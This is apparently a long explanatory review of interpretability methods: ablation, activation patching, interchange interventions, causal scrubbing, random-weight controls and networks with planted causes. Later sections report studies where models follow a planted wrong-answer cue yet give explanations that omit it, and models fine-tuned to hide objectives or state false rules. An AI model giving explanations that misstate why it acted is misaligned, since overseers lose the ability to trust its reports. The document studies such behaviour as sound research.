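In symbols, the first test compares p(refusal | h) with p(refusal), where h stands for the activations. The second uses p(refusal | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the researcher set the activations to h′ rather than observing them at that value. The two tests can give different results. Suppose an early layer detects the word "bomb", which makes a refusal more likely and also alters some activations at layer 12. Those activations will predict refusals even if no later layer uses them, in which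 case overwriting them won't affect refusals. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment that showed no correlation between how easily a classifier could extract a property from a model and how much that property mattered to the model's task.

The third rung is hard to reach in medicine because nobody can observe what would have happened if a patient who took a drug had not taken it. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, a neural network is a closed, deterministic system, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers. Joshi and colleagues still place most such results on the second rung, because a counterfactual also requires specifying what to hold fixed.

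Their objection has little force against a claim about particular numbers, such as "if these activations had been zero, the model would have refused", but more against a claim about a concept. "If the model had not recognised the request as harmful" could correspond to many different changes in the activations, and only some of them might lead to a refusal.

### How often published claims go too far

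Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 interpretability papers and extracted 186 claims. For each claim, it rated the highest rung the method could reach and the rung the wording implied. The wording implied a higher rung than the method could reach in 53.5% of the 185 claims that could be scored. In a typical case, researchers changed some activations, saw the behaviour change, and reported that they had found "the circuit", which suggests that no other circuit could produce the behaviour.

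The percentage depends heavily on the rater. Eight AI models, including Opus, rated the claims from a single fixed prompt. DeepSeek V3 put the share at 34.4%, Mistral Large at 65.6%, and Opus at 41.9%, well below its earlier figure. The seven models that rated every claim all agreed on whether it went too far for only 47.8% of the claims.

No person independently rated the claims, so the study has no human estimate to compare with these. People did define the rungs, review the worked examples that guided the raters, and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84% of the entries needed no correction.

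Some of the uncertainty comes from vocabulary. The instructions to the raters put the verb "encodes" on the third rung, but a checklist for researchers in the same paper puts it on the first. Many researchers use the word loosely, to mean only that a classifier can extract the information. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that rested entirely on conventional wording of this kind, the main figure fell to 47.0%. They say the figure should not be cited as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, which seems right. The study gives good reason to check the method behind a word like "encodes", but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how many papers claim more than their methods support.

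In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited whether papers state the assumptions that their causal conclusions need. Two people coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section devoted to such assumptions, but they would have missed one in the body of a paper. A single coder checked the main text of ten papers and also found no such section, although six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part.

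### Removing a component

Ablation is the simplest internal intervention. A researcher measures a model's performance on a set of prompts, replaces one component's activation with a neutral value, and measures how much the performance falls. The difficult step is deciding which value is neutral.

Setting the activation to zero is common, but zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose a component outputs about 10 on every prompt, and later layers depend on that value. The output carries no information about the prompt, yet replacing the 10 with 0 could make the answer wrong. Replacing the activation with its average avoids the problem in this case. But if a component outputs 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, the average is about 0, which the component never produces, so its effect on later layers is unknown.

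Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* recommends a third option, resampling, which replaces the activation with the one computed on another prompt chosen at random. The new value is one that the component really produces, but it has no connection with the current prompt. This tests whether the component carries information relevant to the task. According to Redwood Research, researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no such information, rather than that the network would work just as well without it.

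### Patching an activation from another run

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect and moves an activation from one run to the other. The sentence about Mary, John and the necklace can serve as an example:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" and save its activations. Subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". Suppose the result is 4, so the model favours Mary.
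2. **Corrupted run.** Change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes John the right answer. Suppose the result is now −1.
3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one attention head insert the activation saved from the clean run. The later layers compute their values from this mixture.
4. **Comparison.** Suppose the result is now 3. Divide the change caused by the patch by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

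normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8

Restoring this one head closed 80% of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effect can be negative, or greater than 1 if the patch overshoots. The effect becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted results are close together. If they were 4 and 3.5, a patched result of 3 would give an effect of −1.

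The effects of different heads need not add up to 1, because heads can be redundant, so an effect of 0.8 does not mean that a head is responsible for 80% of the model's behavior. The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. Both prompts here have the same grammar, so a head that handles only grammar has nearly the same activation in both runs and an effect near 0, even if the model couldn't complete either sentence without it.

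A single number also doesn't show how the researcher collected the data. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers may watch an evaluation as it runs, or steer it towards suspected failures, and then report only a point estimate. Someone who checks the average after every ten prompts and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate the effect. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Asiaee proposes an evaluation whose guarantees hold no matter when the researcher stops.

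### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Both properties depend on the prompts and on what the rest of the network is doing, so it makes little sense to call a component necessary or sufficient without specifying both conditions.

Suppose two components in the bank's model each detect postcode A, and either of them can trigger a refusal. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. An engineer who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both at once would stop every refusal.

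Patching in the other direction also reveals it. The engineer takes an application from postcode B, which the model approves, and inserts the activation of one detector from an application in postcode A. The model now refuses. But this test has a blind spot of its own, which appears when a refusal requires both components:

| How the components combine | Remove one from a postcode A run | Insert one into a postcode B run |
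|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for a refusal | Still refuses | Refuses |
| Both are needed for a refusal | Approves | Still approves |

Inserting one component at a time finds both causes in the first row, each with an effect of 1, but neither in the second. Removing one at a time does the reverse. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse earlier advice to patch in both directions.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that redundancy predictably biases interpretability research. Methods that test whether an effect would disappear without one particular cause will miss causes that can each produce the effect alone. Researchers can test groups of components instead, but the compute required grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, yet its 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

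Mueller raises a second problem, which affects circuit diagrams that link components into chains. A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Suppose a component raises the model's internal estimate of an applicant's income from £20,000 to £30,000, and a later component approves anyone whose estimate is above £45,000. Testing each link separately would show that the first component changes the estimate and that a large enough change in the estimate changes the decision, but not that the first component makes no difference to this applicant's decision.

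If the bank's engineers ablate one postcode detector and the model's decisions stay the same, they have only weak evidence that the model ignores the postcode. They can't yet make that claim to a regulator.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching one component tests whether it matters. Researchers use interchange interventions to test larger claims, such as "the model carries the 1", about which quantities the network computes and how it combines them.

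The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Someone proposes that the network first adds the first two numbers, stores the result at a location called L3, and then adds the third. The network outputs 9 for 1, 3 and 5, and 15 for 4, 5 and 6. Both outputs are correct, but adding the numbers in any other order would give the same results.

The researcher now runs the network on 1, 3 and 5 again, but replaces the activation at L3 with the one from the run on 4, 5 and 6. If the proposal is right, L3 now holds 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 3 = 4. The network should add the original third number, 5, and output 14, which is the wrong answer for both sets of inputs. Rival accounts of L3 predict different outputs:

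| What L3 might hold | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The first number plus the second | (4 + 5) + 5 | 14 |
| The first number plus the third | (4 + 6) + 3 | 13 |
| The second number plus the third | (5 + 6) + 1 | 12 |
| The sum of all three | 4 + 5 + 6 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 3 + 5 | 9 |

This is much more demanding than checking that damage to L3 hurts performance, because every row except the last predicts some change. Anthropic's replacement of Texas with California was persuasive for the same reason, since it changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the specific answer that the explanation had predicted.

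Repeating the swap with many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the proposed algorithm predicts. The Stanford researchers report that a model can perform its task perfectly and still fall short on this measure. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher looked for its intermediate results in the wrong place. A large network has too many possible places to test them all, so researchers use methods that need less computation, such as classifiers trained on the activations, to decide where to look.

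Causal scrubbing swaps activations that an explanation treats as equivalent and checks that performance stays the same. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that judges whether either of the first two numbers in a list of three is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their results, while the third number and component C are irrelevant.

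The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so under the hypothesis A's activation means the same thing in both runs and can be swapped. B's activation can't, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. D's can, since both lists meet the overall condition. C's activation can come from any list. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making randomly chosen swaps wherever the hypothesis allows them, often several in the same run. It then compares the network's average performance with and without the swaps.

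Redwood Research used the method on two small networks, a language model and a classifier that labels strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Part of the hypothesis about the classifier was that two attention heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.

A vague hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing easily. If the hypothesis is only that the output depends on the whole input, it permits hardly any swaps, so performance should not fall. A pass therefore means more when the hypothesis implies that much of the network's activity is irrelevant. Comparing averages can also hide errors in the explanation. If the original network is right on 90% of inputs and the scrubbed one is right on a different 90%, the averages match, but the explanation doesn't account for which inputs the network gets wrong. The circuits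 that reproduced GPT-2 small's successes but few of its errors had a similar weakness.

### Backup components

In the bank example, both detectors were always active. Networks can also contain backup components, which do little until another component fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* described heads in GPT-2 small that started supplying the recipient's name when the researchers ablated the heads that normally supply it.

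Suppose the main head adds 3 to the score for the right name and the backup adds nothing. After the researcher ablates the main head, the backup adds 2. The score falls by only 1, so the main head seems a third as important as it is in normal use.

Researchers can hold the other components at their activations from the normal run, so that the backup cannot react. The score then falls by 3. Resampling can also help, because a backup may respond to a missing signal but not to a plausible wrong one. Both figures are correct. The 3 is what the head contributes on an ordinary run, while an engineer who plans to delete the head can use the 1 to predict how much difference that will make. If a paper reports "the effect of ablating the head" without saying whether the rest of the network was free to adjust, readers can't tell which was measured.

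### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Backup components make a real cause look weak. Patching can also make something look like a cause when it plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. This is mainly a risk when researchers patch only one direction within an activation (one weighted combination of its numbers) because they think it represents a concept.

A component with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The component therefore contributes nothing to the answer, which another part of the network produces.

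Now suppose a search for a direction that controls the answer settles on an equal mixture of the two numbers, (1, 1). The researcher patches along it from a Mary run, where the activation is (1, 0), into a John run, where it is (−1, 0). The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and the part of that difference lying along (1, 1) is (1, 1). The patched activation is therefore:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

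The patch has changed the second number to 1, although that number never varies on ordinary prompts, and this shifts the answer towards Mary. It did so by using the first number, which varies between prompts but has no effect on the answer. The shift is therefore misleading evidence that the researcher has found where the network stores the name.

Patching the whole component exposes the illusion in this example. The activation becomes (1, 0), the second number stays at 0, and the answer doesn't change. If patching a direction within a component has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation.

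Lin and Liu describe how Makelov and colleagues found this kind of illusion in 2024. Patching what seemed to be the correct direction produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the practical examples resulted from how the directions were trained and evaluated.

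A patch that works through a dormant pathway still controls the output. The same applies to steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to make a model more polite or more likely to refuse. Joshi and colleagues regard this as evidence of a way to control the behaviour. Showing that the model itself uses that direction when it refuses requires further evidence.

### Internal states that never occur naturally

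Critics also object more generally that an intervention puts the network in a state no real prompt would produce, so its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. Redwood Research raises this objection to replacing activations with zero or average values. Its own method, resampling activations, only partly avoids the problem. Each resampled activation is realistic on its own, but a run that combines one head's response to Mary with another head's response to John may be as unusual as a run with a zero in it.

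No method can avoid this completely, because separating two causes that normally occur together requires an unusual case, like the £60,000 applicant from postcode A.

A result may come from the component itself or from the way the researcher changed it. To check, Joshi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with zero, average and resampled values, and with different prompt templates. If all three replacements lower the model's accuracy by similar amounts, the method of removal probably isn't responsible, but it may well be if only the zero values lower accuracy. Researchers can also apply an equally large but meaningless change and measure its effect. This is one of several scrambled controls that interpretability studies need.

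### Several mechanisms that all pass

Competing explanations can all pass every intervention test. For example, suppose the adding network has three neurons that each hold one of the input numbers, and an output that adds all three at once, without computing any intermediate sums.

The algorithm that adds the first two numbers first still passes every interchange intervention if the researcher assumes that the first two neurons together store its intermediate sum. Swapping both neurons gives 14, as predicted. The algorithm that adds the last two numbers first also passes if the researcher matches its intermediate sum to the last two neurons, since swapping those gives 12. Both algorithms achieve an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although they add different numbers first and neither describes a step that the network takes. Swapping single neurons would show that each pair holds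 two separate numbers, but testing either algorithm doesn't require those swaps.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of how a network computed a simple logical function. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match the same network. Nobody can list all the candidates in larger networks, but there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear with size, because larger networks offer more places to look for circuits and more ways to match an algorithm to the network.

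The tools that divide activations into features add to the ambiguity. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Removing "the feature for X" may therefore remove something different depending on which autoencoder the feature came from. Analysts' other choices can also change the circuit they find.

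One response is that an explanation needs to be unique only for some purposes. If two accounts of a refusal mechanism predict the same outcome for every prompt and every change an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which alternatives the evidence has not ruled out, and treating a circuit found by intervention only as a way to influence the behaviour unless someone has ruled out the alternatives. This is sensible, but accounts that agree on every case so far may disagree on the next one. If a safety decision will rely on a circuit, researchers should look for a case where the remaining accounts make different predictions.

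### What a successful intervention establishes

Suppose the attention head with an effect of 0.8 gives similar results on 1,000 new sentences, in both patching directions and with several corrupted prompts. The researchers can then say that its activation influences which name GPT-2 small predicts in sentences of this type, and roughly how strongly. This would refute an explanation in which the head plays no part.

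Researchers would need more evidence to say that the head identifies the recipient, because it might only pass on a result computed by an earlier component. If so, patching the earlier component would have a similar effect, and holding the head fixed would block that effect. To call the head indispensable, researchers would need to remove it together with any backups that might hide its importance or take over its role. To call it part of *the* mechanism, they would also need to search for other circuits that do the same job.

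Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and say what would change if an assumption failed. The last item is useful if, for example, a patch turns out to have worked through a dormant pathway. Researchers could then still claim that the patch can change the model's answer, but not that it reveals how the model normally chooses a name.

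The evidence for each of these claims covers only the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues cite ablations that suppressed a behaviour on the test set, although the circuit proved brittle on other inputs. They also cite edits to a model's stored facts that failed when someone paraphrased the question. An engineer who finds activations that restore refusals on 200 known jailbreaks still has to test them on jailbreaks that weren't used to find them.

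## Controls with random networks and scrambled labels

A 2009 brain scan appeared to show activity in a dead salmon that had been given the task of judging people's emotions. A dead fish cannot do this, so the result must have come from the analysis. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) attributed the result to the number of tests. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, the small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain. If a test wrongly flags one inactive voxel in a thousand, it will flag about 130 in a brain with no activity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the active regions disappeared, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

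The salmon served as a null control. With any such control, what matters is the excess:

excess = score on the real system − score on the control

If a method scores 0.80 on a trained network and 0.75 on a copy with random weights, only the 0.05 difference is evidence that the method found something the network learned.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing about language, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Yet several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on the activations also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not trained on.

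These two results probably have different causes. The researchers checked many patterns at many layers, so some correlations would pass by luck, as with the salmon. The probe probably succeeded because the random network passed on information about the words in each sentence, and the probe learned which words go with good reviews. Luck is a less likely explanation for the probe, because a chance pattern would fail on new sentences.

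Méloux and colleagues propose a test that covers both problems:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Give the network new random weights, apply the same method and record the score. Repeat this B times.
3. Count how many of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one.

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

The control used 20 random networks, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. If no random network matches it, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, but if one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095.

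Sentiment probes trained on 1,000 sentences did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks. With only 20 random networks, the test had little power to detect a difference. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger test might have found one.

Other findings survived the comparison with random networks. In BERT's middle layers, a probe for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better on the trained model than on random networks, though this margin was much smaller than its margin over a simple baseline. The researchers also tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and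 randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone predicted location better than guessing, but the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the randomised ones.

### Saliency maps

Researchers had encountered the same problem with image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

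Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the training images. Applied to such a network, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a tool that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model.

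Two simpler methods passed the randomisation test. For a third, integrated gradients, which marks each pixel as counting for or against the predicted class, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After the randomisation, a bird was still recognisable in the map, so someone who only looked at the picture could have missed that the marks for and against no longer matched the originals.

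The choice of images also affects the result. *Sanity Checks* used photographs like the one of the bird, in which an outline of the main object is a plausible map for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Its failure in *Sanity Checks* was good evidence against using it to debug the networks in that study, but did not show that the method ignores the model on every task.

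### Sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked words in a set of texts, and the language model judged from the description whether the marked words activated the feature.

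In the largest model, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained model. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. In the random copies, a word such as "cat" always started from the same numbers. That consistency seems to be enough for a good score, because a feature that responds only to "cat" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

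The features of the trained and random models did differ in a way the score did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random copies, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score cannot show that sparse autoencoders have found something in trained models, not that they find nothing.

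### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Interventions might seem safer because they check what the network does with its activations. The interchange interventions in the adding network swapped the contents of one location. In a larger network, a quantity is rarely stored in one location, so researchers train an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one coordinate, convert the result back and check whether the output matches the proposed algorithm's prediction.

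Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried more flexible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, using sentence completions like the one about Mary, John and the necklace. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task.

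The map itself can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Random weights preserve enough information to identify the input, so a flexible map can compute the order of the names from that information and then construct an activation that leads to the required output. The researchers also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task.

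Linear maps did distinguish the trained model from the random one. They came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. A second comparison revealed a weakness in the flexible maps, which passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names had not appeared in the maps' training data. Using only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, because some networks appear to store information non-linearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a map may be.

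### What a random network preserves

Defenders of these methods can reply that a random network isn't empty. It still turns the same input into the same activations, and different inputs usually into different ones. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose an input x combines a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where D is a table listing the direction of each feature. A layer with random weights W produces

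Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active, but they now point in different directions. A sparse autoencoder that recovers them has found real structure, but that structure came from the input. In other experiments, random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser, so the architecture may also supply some of the structure.

Whether this rescues a finding depends on the claim. A probe could read the postcode from an untrained copy of the bank's model, because the postcode is in the application. It would be right that the activations contain the postcode, but it would tell a regulator nothing about what the model learned to do with it. The control has to remove whatever the claim is about:

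| Control | What an excess over the control supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and retrain the probe | The activations carry information about the label |
| Keep the trained embeddings and randomise the later layers | The later layers learned to add to that information or make it easier to read |
| Randomise all the weights | Training improved on what the input and the architecture already provide |

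A small excess over the random network's score also doesn't mean that the two networks contain the same things. Heap and colleagues found more varied features in their trained models than in the random copies, although the scores were close. Subtracting the control's score measures how much evidence the score provides, but the method may have found more than that.

### Testing whether an explanation uses the cause

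None of these controls checks whether a model uses a particular piece of information when it explains itself. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) built controls to test this, using a cause whose effect on the answer was known.

The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A cue came before each question: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." Option X was always wrong. Eftekharizadeh compared how often a model chose X with and without the cue, then asked it why it had chosen X. The cue raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models and by 29.7 points in a fourth, added later. In three of the four models, explanations attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of items.

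| Model | Rise in choosing X | Explanations that cite the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

When an explanation doesn't mention the cue, the model might have constructed the explanation from the answer alone, or the cue might still have influenced it. Reading more explanations can't show which happened, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue's influence inside the network.

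In a second prompt for each question, the supposed expert named a different wrong option, but the answer to be explained was still X. The main measure was how far an edit to the activations shifted the model's probabilities for the first word of its explanation. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means it shifted the probabilities as far as changing the cue in the prompt did.

Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets before running the tests:

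- **Development, 202 questions.** This set served for building the methods and choosing which layer to edit.
- **Selection, 298 questions.** The finished method ran once on questions from this set, as a check that it worked.
- **Test, 1,616 questions.** The final results come from samples of 200 to 500 questions per model. The software refused to repeat a completed run.

This precaution mattered for Llama-3.2-1B. On the selection questions, one edit had an effect of 0.0018, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test questions the estimate was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

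### Controls for three kinds of evidence

The first method ranked the network's components by their effect on the explanation. A few components seemed to account for much of the cue's influence, but on a second group of questions they did only 1.85 times as well as randomly chosen components of the same kind and layer. Eftekharizadeh had required a factor of 2 and a stronger signal relative to the noise, so the method did not go beyond the development stage.

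The second method patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the probabilities by 0.194. As a control, activations from a run with a different cue were patched in instead, and they moved the probabilities by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect was therefore generic, rather than evidence that information about the cue had carried over. Eftekharizadeh traced it to activations being inserted at the wrong word positions. In a corrected version, the part of the effect that depended on which option the cue named was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

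The main method looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the cue names. Each question has its own effect on the activations, but comparing two runs of the same question cancels it:

difference = effect of naming the new option − effect of naming the old option + noise

Fitting this equation to many questions gives an estimate for every option, and subtracting two estimates gives the direction for a particular change of cue. The estimates predicted the differences very well on questions left out of the fitting. In Llama-3.2-3B, they accounted for about 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95).

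Erasing the cue direction from Llama-3.2-3B's activations had an effect of 0.0028, the largest among the four models but only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. In all three repetitions, it was clearly larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to resemble typical activations. Many studies would have reported from this comparison alone that the explanation uses the cue.

Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels, reassigning them at random for each question. If the cue in a training question had changed from B to D, the scrambled record might show a change from A to C. Fitting the same procedure to these records produced a direction that should no longer represent the named option, but erasing it still reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The result failed because a rule set in advance required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this share to be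 below 50%.

The scrambled direction may be a stricter control than it appears. It is a mixture of differences that all came from changing the cue, and an R² of 0.95 means that the named options explain nearly all the variation in those differences. The mixture probably still lies among the directions that distinguish one option from another, so erasing it could remove some real information about the cue. The result shows that the effect was not specific enough to the particular change of option, but not that it was unrelated to the cue.

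### Checking the size of the edit

Erasing two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. If an activation is (3, 1), erasing the first number changes it by 3 and erasing the second changes it by 1. A larger edit may have a larger effect regardless of what the erased direction represents, so Eftekharizadeh measured the size of every edit.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue edits, so a difference in size does not explain that failure. The random edits were about 1.9 times as large, which made the comparison with the random direction less even. The other two main models failed for different reasons. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect of the cue direction. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the activation's value along the direction with its value under the other cue had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large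 as the effect of actually changing the cue.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the same kind of replacement had an effect of 0.00047, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of it. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass because the rules were fixed beforehand, but the cue edit was nearly three times as large as the scrambled one. If an edit's effect grows in proportion to its size, a scrambled edit of equal size would have reproduced roughly half of the effect, which is close to the rule's cutoff. This is a rough estimate, but it makes the pass much less convincing.

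The pass has another possible explanation. The answer to be explained was always X, so changing the cue from X to another option also meant that the expert no longer agreed with the answer. The edit may have carried over that disagreement rather than the option the expert named. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that varies the two separately.

### Why a failed control does not show absence

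When a result fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes that the influence is "not established". The experiments could have missed an influence because they edited only one direction, at one position, in one layer. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which tends to be an early layer close to the cue's own words, but the explanation may depend on a later layer. The cue might also influence the explanation through several positions at once or in a non-linear form.

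The cue sentence also stays in the prompt while the model explains its answer. Later layers can read it without going through the edited position, so editing that position could have almost no effect even if the explanation depended heavily on the cue.

The known cause in this study influenced the answer, but nobody knew beforehand whether it also influenced the explanation. We therefore can't use the failures to estimate how often these methods would miss such an influence when it exists. To measure that, researchers would need models in which they had created the influence themselves.

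## Tests on systems whose cause was planted

Researchers who build the cause of a behaviour into a model can check any explanation of that behaviour against it. Zaman and Srivastava used this to test faithfulness scores on models altered to treat Berlin or London as the capital of France. Some researchers build small networks that follow a known algorithm, and others train a finished language model to hide a behaviour or an objective.

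### Networks that follow a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head in the next layer averages the marks, so an explanation that gives the head any other job is wrong.

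Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained networks to follow a chosen algorithm. They used the interchange interventions described earlier, swapping an activation in the network and the matching quantity in the algorithm, and penalising the network when the two outputs differed. With this penalty alone, components outside the intended circuit could still affect the output, so the researchers also swapped those components' activations and penalised any resulting change. They made 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified version of the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

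ACDC and subnetwork probing are two methods of finding circuits. ACDC intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, while subnetwork probing uses the network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes). Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had shown no clear winner. On 16 of the new networks, ACDC was clearly better at picking out the true connections (p ≈ 0.0004). But the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of how the researchers had trained them, so the comparison may have been unfair to subnetwork probing.

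When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, some components outside the intended circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zero an unreliable replacement value.

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores they rely on to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made rivals to the known circuit in each of ten of these networks by swapping some of its connections for others, keeping the size the same. They then checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also reproduced more of the network's answers on new inputs. On one task, when they replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, the worse circuit scored better in 71.7% of comparisons with the known one. In those cases, the share of answers it reproduced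 was 61 percentage points lower on average. When they used replacement values from other inputs, the error rate was only 1.1%. The comparison somewhat favours that method, because they also used values from other inputs to decide which circuit was better, but a gap of 61 points is hard to explain that way.

These networks all perform narrow tasks, and most don't process ordinary language. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which a fixed number of neurons are active at a time, so researchers know which neurons a feature-finding tool should recover. Transcoders, which use a few active features to predict a layer's output from its input, matched those neurons more closely than sparse autoencoders did.

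### Models that explain a false rule

Researchers usually plant a cause in a larger language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted explanations as well as causes. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy's hidden rule used between one and four of them. A third of the copies learned to state their true rule, a third to state a false rule based on different information, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI agent then saw ten of a copy's decisions and predicted others, with or without the output of an interpretability tool.

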